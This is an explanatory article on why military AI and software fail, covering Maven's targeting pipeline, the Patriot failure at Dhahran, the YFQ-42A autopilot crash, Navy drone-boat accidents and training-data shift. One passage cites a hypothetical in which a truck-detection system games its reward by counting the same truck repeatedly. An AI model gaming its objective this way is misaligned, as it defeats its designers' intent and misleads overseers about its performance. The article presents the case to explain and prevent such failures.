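# How coding errors, poor data and human bias cause military AI to fail

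## What are coding errors, data faults and human biases in a military AI system?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that once needed human perception or judgement, such as steering a vehicle, recognising a missile launcher in a photograph, sorting intelligence reports or advising a commander on what to strike. Most of it now uses machine learning, in which a program learns how to behave from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

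Military AI systems can fail in ordinary use, without enemy interference, because of coding errors, data faults or human bias. A coding error is a software defect that occurs because the program departs from its specification or because the specification was wrong. A data fault means that the information the system learned from, or works on, is wrong, missing, mislabelled or out of date. Human bias is a systematic slant in the judgement of the people who design, train or use the system. Failures often involve more than one of these.

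### The main kinds of system

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Some air-defence batteries work this way when their crews switch them to automatic mode. Uncrewed vehicles drive, fly or sail themselves for some or all of a mission, and many carry no weapon. Decision-support systems gather information, rank options or recommend actions, while a person formally decides. More recently, staffs have also been able to use large language models for analysis and planning. These models learn from vast amounts of text to produce plausible text. The Pentagon's internal portal, GenAI.mil, offers models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

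The effect of a mistake depends on the kind of system. *AI and International Security*, a report by Puscas for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes a scenario in which a surveillance drone is flying near a disputed border. Its vision-based guidance fails over a cluttered landscape of mountains, lakes and settlements, and the drone enters the neighbouring country's airspace. In a decision-support system, a similar misreading would appear as a mark on a screen and would have no effect until somebody acted on it.

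### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

Project Maven is a United States programme that began by applying machine learning to drone video. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded it in April 2017 with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He told the team to organise a data-labelling effort, obtain algorithms and fit them into existing programmes in 90-day sprints, starting with software to detect and classify objects for the campaign against Islamic State. The team's head, Colonel Drew Cukor, described an algorithm as about 75 lines of Python code inside a larger container of software and hardware. According to a 2017 article on the Department of War website, the immediate focus was 38 classes of object. Google, the original technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested,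 and the data-analysis company Palantir took over, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026).

The Maven Smart System grew out of the project. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, calls it an AI-based decision-support system and traces how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed it through the Scarlet Dragon exercises. At least 21 private software and AI companies took part. According to Tom's Hardware's account of Palantir's demonstrations, the platform draws on more than 150 data sources. It marks potential targets with yellow boxes, outlines friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue, and recommends a weapon for each target.

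Use of the Maven Smart System has grown quickly. In May 2024 the Pentagon planned for thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A senior official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). On 1 October the Marine Corps extended accounts to authorised personnel at every echelon (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). NATO (2026) announced that its own version reached full technical operational capability in June, though Germany and France have not adopted the system in their own forces (TVN24, *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*). NATO's version also includes large language models, so decision support and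 language models are already hard to separate (Resilience Media, *NATO Deploys Palantir’s AI Warfighting Platform Amid Renewed Push for Interoperability*).

Harper reports that officials credit Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. In *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, Terrill (2026) reports that officials said the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day. These figures come from the department that runs Maven, and none of them measures how often its detections were right.

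(Readers of recent US documents will meet a different vocabulary. The Pentagon office that supports Maven became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, and official papers now use "Super Intelligence" for the same technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).)

### One detection, from satellite to gun

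Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, an Army targeting officer, described the working sequence in mid-2023 in *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. BAS-T (Broad Area Surveillance – Targeting) is a part of Maven that searches satellite images for equipment such as missile launchers, towed artillery and radars.

Operational data is the information a finished military AI system works on in use. It includes optical and radar satellite images, maps and target records. This data can be faulty from the start. Cloud may hide half the scene in an optical image, or the record of what a building is for may be years old.

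A computer-vision model then detects objects in the image and assigns each one a class and a score. It learns to recognise objects from its training data, the examples it is given before use. For Maven, these are millions of images that people have labelled. If the labellers confused two kinds of truck, or few of the images showed snow, the model will tend to confuse those trucks or miss objects in snow. The labels also depend on human judgement, because somebody had to decide what counted as a military truck.

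The model can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a report of something that is not there, such as a "launcher" that is really a civilian lorry. A missed detection is a real launcher that goes unreported. Such systems typically show only detections that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real launchers but also mistakes more lorries for launchers, and raising it does the reverse. Whoever sets the threshold has to judge which error is worse.

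Conventional software then displays the detection as a live layer in the Maven Smart System, where the whole staff can see it. After vetting, the detection moves to a tool called Target Workbench, and from there to the Army's artillery fire-control system or onto a military data link. At each handover, the software must pass on a position, a time and an identity in a form the receiving system can use. Ordinary coding errors are common in this kind of work, such as a swapped coordinate, a wrong time zone or one vehicle entered twice. Limited capacity can also be a problem. Chabrier-Montijo explains that the corps did not use one older coordination system because it could not process the increased data streams.

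The screen is also part of the system, and a coloured box on it can misdirect the operator's attention. If the designers left out the date of the image, or the no-strike list failed to load and the blue outline never appeared, the operator would have little reason to doubt what the screen showed.

Intelligence officers and imagery analysts check each detection against standards the commander has approved, including a list of the most valuable targets. This check is the main human safeguard, but it is also where automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, can do the most damage. The staff have little time for each check. Probasco reports that the corps matched the performance of a celebrated Iraq-war targeting cell with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000, and that Army leaders hope for a thousand decisions an hour. At that rate, if 20 people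 shared the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

A unit then fires on the target. In an exercise in January 2023, the corps sent targets to an artillery brigade's fire-control system at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, and the brigade carried out a live fire. A B-52 also dropped live ordnance at Fort Liberty in North Carolina. In a later exercise, according to the Department of War, a rocket-launcher unit received targeting data through Maven while training to deploy from a transport aircraft.

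Human mistakes can also become data faults. Analysts accept or reject a model's detections, and developers use those verdicts to improve it. An analyst who hurriedly accepts a false alarm may harm the decision at hand and also give a later model a bad example to learn from, which may be hard to trace.

### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who study dependable systems use three words for what everyday speech calls a mistake. A fault is the defect itself. An error is the wrong internal state that the defect produces. A failure is wrong behaviour that somebody outside the system can observe. (A "coding error", in spite of its name, is a fault in this vocabulary.)

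Suppose a routine drops the minus sign from longitudes west of Greenwich. The fault can go unnoticed for years while a unit trains in Germany, where longitudes are positive. When the unit moves to North Carolina, the software stores a position on the wrong side of the world, which is an error. If the fire-control system passes that position to a gun crew, the system has failed. An operator who sees the symbol in central Asia and deletes it prevents the failure, but a displacement of 200 metres would be much harder to spot.

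The terms fault, error and failure also apply to a learned model. The fault might be a training set with no examples of snow, the error might be a high score for the wrong class, and the failure might be the nomination of something that is not a target. The next component then receives that nomination as faulty operational data. An investigation that stops at the first visible malfunction can therefore blame the wrong part.

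### Why a learned model can fail when no line of code is wrong

In conventional software, a programmer can, at least in principle, find the line of code that caused a problem, but a learned model may have no such line. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) explains why with a small curve-fitting example.

A model is a function *f* with adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters until *f*(*x*) comes as close as possible to the known answer *y* across all the examples. For an image, *x* is the list of pixel values and *y* might be 1 if a launcher is present and 0 if not; the model then estimates the probability of *y* given *x*. In the toy example, the true relation is *y* = *x*², and the model is trained on eleven slightly inaccurate points. The fitted curve follows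 the true one where the points lie close together, but drifts away from it across a wide gap between the eighth and ninth points. A more flexible function, such as a deep neural network, could swing wildly in that gap.

The fitting program worked correctly and found the curve that best matched its examples, but the examples had a gap. The function still returns a value for every input. For inputs unlike anything in training, that value is little better than a guess, though it may look no different from a reliable one.

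Ordinary testing can miss this. Developers usually hold back part of the original collection as a test set, so the test set has the same gaps as the training data. Problems arise under distribution shift, when the conditions a model meets in use differ from those it learned from. Puscas gives the example of a model trained on thousands of images of ships that fails to recognise one because the weather has changed. Soldiers told Probasco's team about a milder case with Maven, in which an algorithm's performance degraded as the weather shifted, though it still worked. They consulted the developers to improve it, which is encouraging, but this response depended on users noticing the decline.

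The shift may also be in what a scene means. Stadelmann and colleagues imagine a system that ranks a site highly because it matches a pattern of hostile activity from earlier conflicts. A civilian logistics operation now produces the same pattern, so the recommendation is wrong even though the match is accurate.

A model's confidence score offers some protection if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About nine in ten of the detections it scores at 0.9 should be real, but the score does not show which ones are false. A model calibrated under one set of conditions can also lose its calibration under another. Better techniques for estimating uncertainty exist, but Stadelmann and colleagues point out that they often need considerable computing power and expertise, and that many existing systems lack them.

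Small error rates also add up. The same paper describes an inspection model that is right on 95% of image patches. An object that takes 30 patches to cover has a 78.5% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of at least one wrong result. This assumes that errors are independent. In practice they probably cluster, since one bank of fog spoils many neighbouring patches, and that would lower the figure. The chance of an error still rises with the number of patches, and a satellite search covers far more ground than 30 patches.

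Some failures that look like faults of learning begin with the specification. In one hypothetical from Puscas, designers reward a target-recognition system for each military truck it detects, and it scores best by circling a small area and detecting the same truck repeatedly. This is a coding error under the definition given earlier, and more data would not help much because the designers rewarded the wrong thing. In a different example, a ground vehicle's navigation model comes to rely on trees as a sign of warehouses because the two happened to appear together in what it had encountered. Here the task may be specified correctly, and the fault is in the data the model learned from.

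### Three meanings of "bias"

Statistical bias is error that leans consistently in one direction rather than scattering randomly. A detector that always undercounts vehicles in snow is biased in this sense, even if nobody is treated unfairly. Designers also build in some bias on purpose, because they must assume something about what patterns to look for. Stadelmann and colleagues note that learning without such assumptions is futile.

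Social bias is a systematic error that disadvantages some groups of people for reasons irrelevant to the task. A model might rate men from one ethnic group as more likely to be fighters because the people who labelled its training examples assumed they were.

Cognitive biases in human judgement include overconfidence, anchoring (sticking too closely to the first answer one sees) and automation bias (relying too much on a machine's output). The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is the better guide. Experts are prone to these biases too, and a heavy workload makes it harder for them to stay alert.

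The meanings of "bias" are easy to confuse because one kind of bias can produce another. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a language model that was explicitly told a surgeon was a boy's father, then asked who the surgeon was to the boy. It answered that the surgeon was his mother. A similar riddle, written to expose the assumption that surgeons are men, is common on the web, and the model reproduced that riddle's usual answer. Text meant to correct a social bias had produced a statistical one. The kinds of bias also need different remedies. More pictures of snow may fix the undercounting detector but won't help a tired analyst, so a claim to have "checked a system for bias" means little unless it specifies which kind.

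### Accident and attack

All the failures above are accidental. Puscas distinguishes unintended safety risks, which come from the limits of the technology, from security risks, which come from people deliberately trying to compromise a system. She treats human–machine interaction as a further source of risk, since accidents can happen even when the technology works as intended.

Intent separates an accident from an attack, though the symptoms may be identical. Corrupted data, for example, can come from a failing sensor or from an intruder. In the border scenario, the drone carries vision-based guidance partly in case an enemy jams or fakes its satellite navigation signals. If an enemy did so and sent the drone across the border, that would be an attack. Instead, nobody interferes, the backup fails on difficult terrain, and the drone ends up in the same airspace. Accidents and attacks also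 overlap in their causes, because an attacker may be able to exploit a model that breaks down easily when conditions change.

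## How does faulty code make military systems fail?

Faulty code makes a military system fail by producing a wrong value, such as a time, weight or position, which the rest of the system uses as if it were right. The crew may notice nothing until a missile gets through or an aircraft hits the ground.

Coding errors fall into three broad types, and each needs a different check:

- An implementation error is a departure from the specification. The designers asked for the right thing, but the programmers wrote something else or left part of it out. A careful review of the code can find it.
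- A requirements error is a mistake in the specification itself. The program does what the designers asked, so comparing the code with the specification reveals nothing. The designers in Puscas's hypothetical, who rewarded a system for every truck it detected, made a requirements error.
- An integration error lies in the connection between components. Each component works on its own, but one might send a distance in metres while the other reads it as feet. Tests of the separate components will not show the problem.

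An accident can involve more than one of these.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Saǧlam (2016), in *Deadly Round-Off Error*, puts the number of injured at 98. A Patriot air-defence unit called Alpha Battery was protecting the air base there, but it did not fire. (In 2003 Patriot batteries made the opposite mistake and shot down friendly aircraft.)

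The Patriot's software in 1991 used no machine learning, so investigators could trace the failure to particular instructions. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, interviewed the Army's software maintainers, read the relevant programs and checked the key calculations. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) attributes the failure to how the computer calculated time.

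A Patriot radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects something that resembles a Scud, the computer predicts where the object should be next and marks out a limited area of airspace there, called the range gate. The computer then processes only the echoes from inside the gate. If the object appears there, the computer confirms it as a Scud and tracks it; otherwise, it treats the first detection as a false alarm.

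To make the prediction, the computer multiplies the missile's speed by the time since the last detection. Any error in that time therefore moves the gate.

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched the system on, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. Computers do this arithmetic in binary, where 0.1 is a repeating fraction (0.000110011001100…), as one third is in decimals. The Patriot's computer did arithmetic with only 24 bits, so it used a shortened version of 0.1 that was too small by about 95 billionths of a second.

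That loss recurred with every tick. After 8 hours, or 288,000 ticks, the calculated time was 0.0275 seconds behind the true time. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, it was 0.3433 seconds behind. The table shows GAO's figures for the resulting shift in the range gate, plus a column calculated from the Scud speed given elsewhere in GAO's report.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Range-gate shift, GAO (metres) | Shift at 3,750 mph (metres) |
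|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 276 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 414 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 575 |

The two distance columns differ because GAO's shifts imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second (687 ÷ 0.3433), while the speed GAO states for a Scud, about 3,750 miles per hour, is only 1,676 metres per second. GAO does not explain the difference. Every row implies roughly the same speed, so 2,000 looks like a round figure chosen for the calculation, and probably not a measurement of the missile that hit Dhahran. In a 1991 online post, Orr relayed a press account in which a retired officer from the Patriot project said the Dhahran missile was unusually fast. This evidence is third-hand, and GAO's findings do not depend on it.

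The discrepancy doesn't change the main conclusion. Officials at the Army's Patriot Project Office told GAO that the system would not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%. Israeli data showed a 20% shift after 8 hours. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so it would reach 50% after about 20 hours, and Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

The crew could not have seen any of this on their screens. A unit further forward had tracked the Scud on its way to Dhahran, and the crew were expecting it, but Saǧlam reports that it never appeared on their display.

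### Why the clock error did not cancel

A slow clock should not, by itself, spoil this kind of prediction. In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), Skeel pointed out that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not the total time since start-up. If both readings are almost equally late, the error nearly disappears when the computer subtracts one from the other. The remaining error is about 0.0001% of the interval, far too little to matter.

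Skeel, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, inquired further and found the missing step. Programmers had written the original software in assembly language about 20 years earlier. During the Gulf conflict they modified it several times to cope with fast ballistic missiles, and at least one modification added a subroutine that converted clock time more accurately. The program needed this subroutine in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them.

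Suppose two pulses arrive exactly one second apart, 100 hours after start-up. The true times are 360,000 and 360,001 seconds. If the computer converts both times with the old method, it gets 359,999.6567 and 360,000.6567, which are still one second apart to within about a millionth of a second. If it converts the earlier time with the old method and the later one with the new, it subtracts 359,999.6567 from 360,001.0000 and gets 1.3433 seconds. It then places the range gate too far along the missile's path, by more than the distance the missile flies in a third of a second.

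Improving only some of the conversions therefore did more harm than the original flaw. If the programmers had left every conversion alone, or replaced every one, the error would have almost completely cancelled out.

Skeel's account is persuasive because it produces the same 0.3433 seconds and explains why the total running time mattered, although he does not name the people he consulted and GAO does not mention any missing subroutine calls. By his account, the Dhahran failure was an implementation error, because the programmers meant to convert time more accurately wherever the program needed it, but the finished code did so only in some places.

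The old requirements made the result much worse. According to GAO, the Patriot's designers expected it to operate in Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. They also expected it to run for only a few hours at one location before moving to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia and Israel, batteries generally stayed in place, and the missiles they faced flew at about Mach 5. If crews had moved every few hours as planned, the gate would have shifted too little for anyone to notice.

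Haste probably contributed as well. According to Saǧlam, Colonel David Heebner, who commanded the US Patriot crews in Israel, said engineers had made two wartime software updates in two weeks, work that would normally have taken two years. The engineers tested the updates in simulation and with a live firing, but the fault remained. A short simulated battle would not have exposed it if the clock always started near zero.

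### The vague warning and the late patch

The Army knew about the shifting gate two weeks before the attack. The Patriot had no internal data recorder, and US commanders had decided against using portable recorders because they feared these might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February the Patriot Project Office received their data, which showed the 20% shift after 8 hours.

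GAO found that Army officials considered the Israeli experience atypical and assumed that other crews were not running their systems for 8 hours or more at a time. The officials confirmed the loss of accuracy, corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. But they never used the Israeli data to calculate how long a battery could run before it stopped tracking Scuds, although simple proportion would have given them a figure of 20 hours.

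On 21 February the office warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, and told them a software change was coming. It did not say how long was too long. Officials told GAO they had seen no need for more detail because they presumed nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose targets. Alpha Battery must have begun its 100 hours of continuous running at about the time the office sent this warning.

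A restart would have solved the problem temporarily by setting the clock back to zero. It took 60 to 90 seconds, and with six batteries at Dhahran, the crews could have taken turns. They only needed to know how many hours the system could safely run between restarts, but the message did not include that number.

Cassettes carrying the corrected software left McGuire Air Force Base in the United States on 23 February and reached Riyadh the next day, but Saǧlam notes that they did not have the highest delivery priority. They arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging air and ground transport in wartime.

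The coding error explains why Alpha Battery did not fire, but the soldiers might have died even if the clock had been right, because the Patriot may not have been very good at destroying Scuds. In *Operation Desert Storm*, Davis (1992) told Congress on behalf of GAO that the evidence did not support the Army project manager's assessment of the missile's overall performance. Saǧlam cites a separate GAO finding that there was strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of engagements. The lack of strong evidence in the other engagements does not prove that the Patriot failed in them, but it means no one can say with confidence that the patch would have saved the 28 soldiers.

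### The YFQ-42A crash

The YFQ-42A is an uncrewed jet that General Atomics builds for the US Air Force. It belongs to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, in which semi-autonomous drones are meant to fly alongside a crewed fighter and take direction from its pilot. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off near the company's airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss.

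General Atomics attributed the crash to an autopilot miscalculation for the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity in *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). The company and the Air Force jointly reviewed the accident, and technical authorities approved software changes. Flights resumed on 20 May, according to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap*, a little over six weeks after the crash.

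An autopilot needs accurate figures for weight and balance because these determine how an aircraft responds to its controls. If the centre of gravity is further back than the software assumes, for example, the same movement of the tail surfaces will raise or lower the nose more sharply than expected. The autopilot may then overcorrect. An aircraft might have time to recover at high altitude, but it has very little just after take-off. General Atomics has not described the YFQ-42A crash in this much detail, so whether it happened this way is unknown.

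General Atomics' president, David Alexander, said the fault came from a new high-performance autopilot developed for the prototype, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, so the autopilot had flown on it for at most about eight months. General Atomics has flown drones for more than 30 years, but that experience offered limited protection against a mistake in new code.

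On this evidence, the crash is best classed provisionally as an implementation error, because "miscalculation" suggests that the program did not calculate what it was meant to. If the engineers had specified the wrong formula or had not considered a particular fuel load, it would be a requirements error. If the formula was right but someone had entered the wrong weight, the fault would be in the operational data. Any of these faults could have led to a software change.

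It is also doubtful whether the crash was an AI failure in any useful sense. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* explains that the aircraft has two separate layers of software. The autopilot is part of the flight autonomy software, which handles the basics of flying. The "AI pilot", which Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are developing for the programme, sits above that layer and chooses manoeuvres in response to a human operator's directions. The published finding concerns only the autopilot. Yet OECD's *AI-Enabled Combat Drone Crashes During Test in California* (2026), an automatically generated entry in an incident database, describes the crash as a malfunction of the AI system. Anyone who counts military AI accidents from such a database should check which software failed.

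The Air Force presented the episode as a success for its approach to testing. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees its fighter programmes, said it was better to accept risk during testing than in operations. There is a good argument for this, because an uncrewed aircraft that crashes in the desert costs money but kills no one. But tests can only expose errors that occur under the test conditions. The Patriot's error stayed hidden as long as everyone assumed the system would run only for short periods.

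The loss did not delay the programme for long. On 18 June, about ten weeks after the crash, Scanlon (2026) reported in *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* that the aircraft could enter production. By 1 December, a YFQ-42A, now nicknamed Vengeance, had fired an air-to-air missile from its internal bay at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).

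### The drone-boat accidents of 2025

Two accidents during US Navy tests off California in the summer of 2025 are harder to explain, because the Navy has published much less about them.

The first incident happened on 23 June in Channel Islands Harbor, while a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out to sea. The uncrewed vessel's engine turned on, and the vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers pulled the captain from the water, and he declined medical attention. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson said a preliminary investigation indicated that the vessel had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The Navy did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a technical malfunction had caused the command.

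The Maritime Executive's later article, *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025), attributes the command to a human participant, which goes further than the Navy's statement. Whoever or whatever sent the command, no safeguard stopped the engine from starting while the vessel was under tow.

In the second accident, in July, an uncrewed boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, an uncrewed boat from a rival manufacturer struck the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and identified the manufacturers as Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. Judging by appearance, The Maritime Executive took the stalled boat to be a Saronic Corsair and the moving one to be a BlackSea GARC (Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft), which seemed to continue on its course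 afterwards.

One boat stopped when it should have kept going, and another failed to avoid it. The software glitch that officials were working on may explain the stall, but it does not explain why the second boat neither steered away nor stopped.

The only public explanation covering both accidents comes from one anonymous person with direct knowledge, who told Reuters that software failures and human error caused them. These included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomous software. If that is right, both accidents were mainly integration errors, because one company's boat was carrying, or receiving instructions from, another company's software, and the two systems had to interpret each other's messages correctly.

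That classification rests on a single source. Two people also told Reuters that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomous control software for some of the vessels. The pause suggests concern about the software but doesn't prove that it caused either accident. L3Harris said it stood behind the product's safety and integrity. OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* labels both accidents as AI failures but adds no evidence about their cause.

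The known equipment losses were smaller than in the YFQ-42A crash. A support boat capsized and two drone boats collided, but Reuters gave no estimate of the damage. Such accidents could become more expensive, because the Navy wants boats that move in swarms without human command and cost up to a few million dollars each. Ukraine's sea drones, now fighting in the Black Sea, are mostly remote-controlled and cost close to $250,000 each. Autonomous swarms need far more software than remote-controlled boats, and more connections between different companies' products.

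A coding error can also affect a whole fleet at once, because, unlike a worn bearing in one boat, a software defect is present in every boat that runs the same version. One correction can likewise repair every boat, provided it reaches the crews in time. By August 2025 BlackSea had delivered more than 100 GARCs. Mail.ru's *США начали использовать беспилотные катера в войне с Ираном*, citing Reuters, reports that GARCs have since spent more than 450 hours at sea in operations during the conflict with Iran. *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the Navy first used one in a live-fire exercise in July 2026.

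### Coding errors particular to AI software

A learned model sits inside a large amount of conventional code, which collects the sensor data, prepares it, runs the model and passes on the result. Any of the errors described above can occur in that code. Machine learning also adds its own defects, which are hard to notice because the program keeps running.

The most common coding error is a mismatch in preprocessing. Before a model sees an image, software resizes it and converts its pixels into a standard range of numbers. Developers write this step for training, and another team often rewrites it for the vehicle or the command post, perhaps in a different programming language. If the two versions differ, the model receives inputs in a form it was not trained on.

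A much simplified missile-launcher detector might add up weighted pixel values, subtract a fixed 1 to get a score *s*, and turn the score into a probability with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ). In training, the software divides every pixel's brightness by 255, so that the values run from 0 to 1. For one picture of a lorry, the weighted pixels add up to 0.5, so *s* = −0.5 and the probability that the object is a missile launcher is 0.38. This is below the system's threshold of 0.5, so it reports nothing.

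Suppose the programmers of the fielded version forget to divide by 255. The weighted pixels add up to 127.5, *s* becomes 126.5, and the probability is almost exactly 1, so the lorry appears on the screen as a near-certain launcher. The program does not crash or display an error message, because the input is still a grid of numbers of the right size.

Engineers would probably catch such an obvious mistake on the first day, since every lorry would set off an alarm. A smaller mismatch is more dangerous. The fielded software might swap the red and blue channels, or shrink images by a slightly different method. The model would still recognise most vehicles but miss a few more than it should, and users might reasonably attribute the extra misses to the weather.

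The usual accuracy test can miss this too. If developers run the held-out test images through the training version of the preprocessing, they never test the code that will run in the field. They can check for differences directly by sending the same image through both versions and comparing the outputs. This takes little effort, but developers have to think of doing it.

A preprocessing mismatch is an integration error similar to the one at Dhahran, where two parts of a program converted time differently. Either method would have worked if the programmers had used it throughout. In both cases, inspecting one conversion alone would not reveal how much harm the mismatch could do.

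A similar error can produce wrong labels. A model usually outputs a number, which separate software looks up in a list of labels such as "launcher". If developers add a new class and retrain the model, but the display still uses the old list, the label for every class after the new one may be off by one. The model could then classify an ambulance correctly while the screen labels it an armoured vehicle.

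Missing data causes another silent failure. Programmers often fill a gap with a default value so the software can keep running. If an altimeter stops sending data and the code inserts a zero, a model may treat it as a real altitude. A conventional program can make the same mistake, but its programmers can write a rule that rejects an altitude of zero in flight. With a learned model, somebody has to add that check around the model.

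Engineers also sometimes store a model's parameters with fewer bits so that it will fit on a drone's small computer. This usually reduces accuracy only slightly, but it can still move a borderline detection's score across the threshold, so the deployed model may not behave exactly like the one that passed the tests.

### Code written by AI models

None of these accidents is evidence about code written by AI models. The Patriot's software is far older than those models. General Atomics attributed its crash to a miscalculation but did not say who wrote the faulty code or what tools they used, and the Navy did not give this information in its statement on the capsizing either.

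A language model can produce code that runs and looks convincing but departs from the specification. This is an implementation error like any other, but reviewers who are short of time may find it harder to spot than a clumsy mistake. But a tool that reliably searched code would have helped the programmers who updated the Patriot, who had to find about half a dozen places in a program of more than a million lines. To find out whether AI-written code fails more or less often than other code, investigators would need a record of which lines a model produced and who checked them.

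## How does poor training data make a military model fail?

Poor training data can make a military model fail even if its code is flawless. The model learns whatever patterns best fit its examples, and some of those patterns do not hold in war. There may be too few examples, or they may show the wrong conditions, be mislabelled or come from an unrealistic simulation. They may also let the model recognise a vehicle by the ground around it.

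These faults enter the system before anyone uses it, unlike faults in operational data, such as an outdated target record.

### Too few examples of war

Armed forces cannot easily photograph an opponent's missile launchers from every side, whereas a company that builds self-driving cars can film more streets whenever it needs more data. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* notes that a military may have many overhead images but very few of any other kind, because the others were of no use on the battlefield. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2024) adds that cost, law and ethics restrict what data developers can collect.

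A model trained on few examples can learn to rely on incidental details. If all twelve training photographs of a launcher show it with a hatch open, the model may use the open hatch to identify launchers and miss those with closed hatches.

A shortage of images also makes test results unreliable. If the test set contains 20 images of the launcher and the model gets 18 right, it scores 90%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97% (a 95% confidence interval).

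A large dataset can also contain little variety. A drone that films one lorry for a minute at 30 frames per second produces 1,800 images, all of the same lorry on the same road in the same light. If developers split these frames at random between the training and test sets, the test set will contain near-copies of the training images, and the model can score well by memorising those images. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, a study of radar images, Shaya (2026) warns of this problem with pictures of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions.

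### Training in the wrong conditions

A large training set doesn't help much if it shows the wrong conditions. Suppose a model correctly identifies vehicles in 95% of desert images but only 30% of snow images (the figures are invented). Its developers test it on 900 desert images and 100 snow images. It gets 855 of the desert images and 30 of the snow images right, so they report an accuracy of 88.5%.

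An army then uses the model in a northern winter, where 90% of the images show snow. Out of every 1,000 images, the model gets 95 desert images and 270 snow images right, so its accuracy is 36.5%.

The model is the same, but the proportion of desert images, *p*, has changed. The model's overall accuracy is 0.95*p* + 0.30(1 − *p*). The developers calculated 88.5% correctly for one mix of conditions, but the army met a different mix.

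The overall figure also did not show where the errors were. Of the 115 mistakes in the test, 70 came from the 100 snow images. Separate scores for desert and snow would have exposed the weakness before deployment, but developers can only score conditions separately if they have thought to record them. If 99% of the test images had been of desert, the same model's reported accuracy would have been even higher, at 94.4%.

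In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) describe a similar hypothetical case in which a vision model trained mostly on desert terrain struggles in jungle. They warn that a single field demonstration might not reveal this weakness.

The angle of view can matter as much as the weather. Shaya measured its effect with ATRNet-STAR, a public collection of radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. The images were taken at four depression angles, which measure how steeply the radar points down at the ground. Shaya trained networks on some angles and tested them on the others, always with 230 images per vehicle type so that the amount of data could not affect the comparison.

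A network was right 83–89% of the time when tested at the angle it had trained on. Average accuracy fell to 57% at 15° from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Random guessing would give 2.5%. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help, because it left fewer images at the training angle closest to the test angle. An armed force that could collect more images at every angle might do better.

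### The 2021 Air Force trial

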